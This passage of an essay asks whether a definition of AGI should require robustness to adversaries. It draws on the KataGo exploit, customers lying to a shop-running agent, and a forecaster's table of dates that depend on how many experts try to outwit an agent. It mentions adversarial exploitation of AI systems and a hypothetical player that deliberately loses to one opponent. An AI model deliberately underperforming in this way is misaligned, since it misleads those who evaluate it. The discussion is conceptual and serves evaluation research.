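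The other reason is that an agent running a shop, answering customers or bargaining with suppliers will meet people who want to cheat it. Claudius could look up products and answer questions well enough, but it was not fit to run a shop until it could deal with customers who lied. If AGI is supposed to mean a system that can take over most human work, the definition has to cover this kind of work.

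These reasons support testing a system's performance at a job while someone tries to make it fail. They give weaker support to Turing's version, in which the system has to hide what it is. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, said that people might still be able to tell AI from humans long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. A machine can reveal that it isn't human by being too good at something, such as instantly multiplying two five-digit numbers. Someone who identifies a machine this way has beaten it at imitation without showing that it lacks any ability that matters.

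### No system survives an unlimited search

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, argues against judging a system by its worst defeat. It considers a ranking based on the game of matching pennies. Opponents are grouped into classes by how much computing they use, and a player's rank is the highest class in which it beats every opponent. If a very strong player were changed only so that it deliberately lost whenever it recognised one particular opponent from the lowest class, it would fall to the bottom of the ranking despite being almost identical to the original. The paper adds that people could also end up at the bottom, and concludes that average results are more meaningful.

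A fault like KataGo's would barely affect an average score against ordinary opponents. But any complex system probably has faults, and a critic with unlimited time to search will eventually find one. A definition of AGI that required a system to have no faults would exclude every machine and, very probably, every person.

The requirement also becomes stricter as attackers improve. *Identity from the Outside* suggests that a machine seems less human as its judges learn more ways to probe it. An unchanged system could pass in 2029 and fail in 2031 because people had found a new trick. It would be strange to say that the system had stopped being a general intelligence, even if it was no longer an efficient agent relative to those people.

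### Limits that would make the requirement fair

A time limit is the easiest restriction to impose on opponents. Kurzweil's judges have two hours with each candidate, and Shane Legg would give his teams a few months. But limiting the length of a contest does not limit how much preparation goes into it. Pelrine played KataGo at normal speed, using a plan that an attacking program had developed over about a million training games.

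Giving both sides equal resources would deal with that, if the total included everything each side used to prepare. KataGo fails by this standard too, since its attacker used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Resources are much harder to compare when a person faces a frontier model. It is not obvious how to weigh a journalist's afternoon against the hundreds of millions of dollars spent developing the model, or whether to count the journalist's education.

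A third possibility is to let the system learn between attempts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a version of matching pennies that gives players time to learn their opponent before the scoring starts. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) allows similar preparation in a test where one language model has to pass itself off as another. The imitating model may talk to a copy of its target without a time limit before the questioning starts. A single failure counts little against a system that can learn, but it counts more if the same trick works again the next day.

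Learning seems the most useful of these limits because it separates a system that has a fault from one that cannot correct its faults. The test would still need a fixed number of attempts, or persistence alone would decide the result. It would also need people in the same position as the machine, as in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

### One forecaster, several dates

A hypothetical forecaster in December 2026 believes that an expert who spends an afternoon trying to outwit the best available agent has a 64% chance of success, and that this chance will halve every year, to 32% at the end of 2027 and 16% a year later. If the chance is *q* and *n* experts each make one independent attempt, the probability that no one outwits the agent is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The forecaster says that AGI has arrived once this probability reaches one half.

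| What "general" means | Date |
|---|---|
| Broad: attempts almost any written task, at least as well as an unskilled person | 2023 |
| Adaptive: does better than the average person at unfamiliar games | September 2026 |
| Not outwitted by one expert | End of 2027 |
| Not outwitted by any of 10 experts | End of 2030 |
| Not outwitted by any of 100 experts | End of 2033 |

The first date follows from Morris and colleagues' rating of ChatGPT. The second is based on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's standard harness, which was higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, though the two figures come from different games. If "adaptive" also requires a system to keep what it learns from month to month, that date has not yet arrived.

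The last three dates come from the same belief about progress and differ only because the number of experts differs. Each tenfold increase in that number adds about three years, and with no limit on the number, there is no date. Two forecasters who say 2027 and 2033 may therefore agree completely about how good AI is and how fast it is improving.
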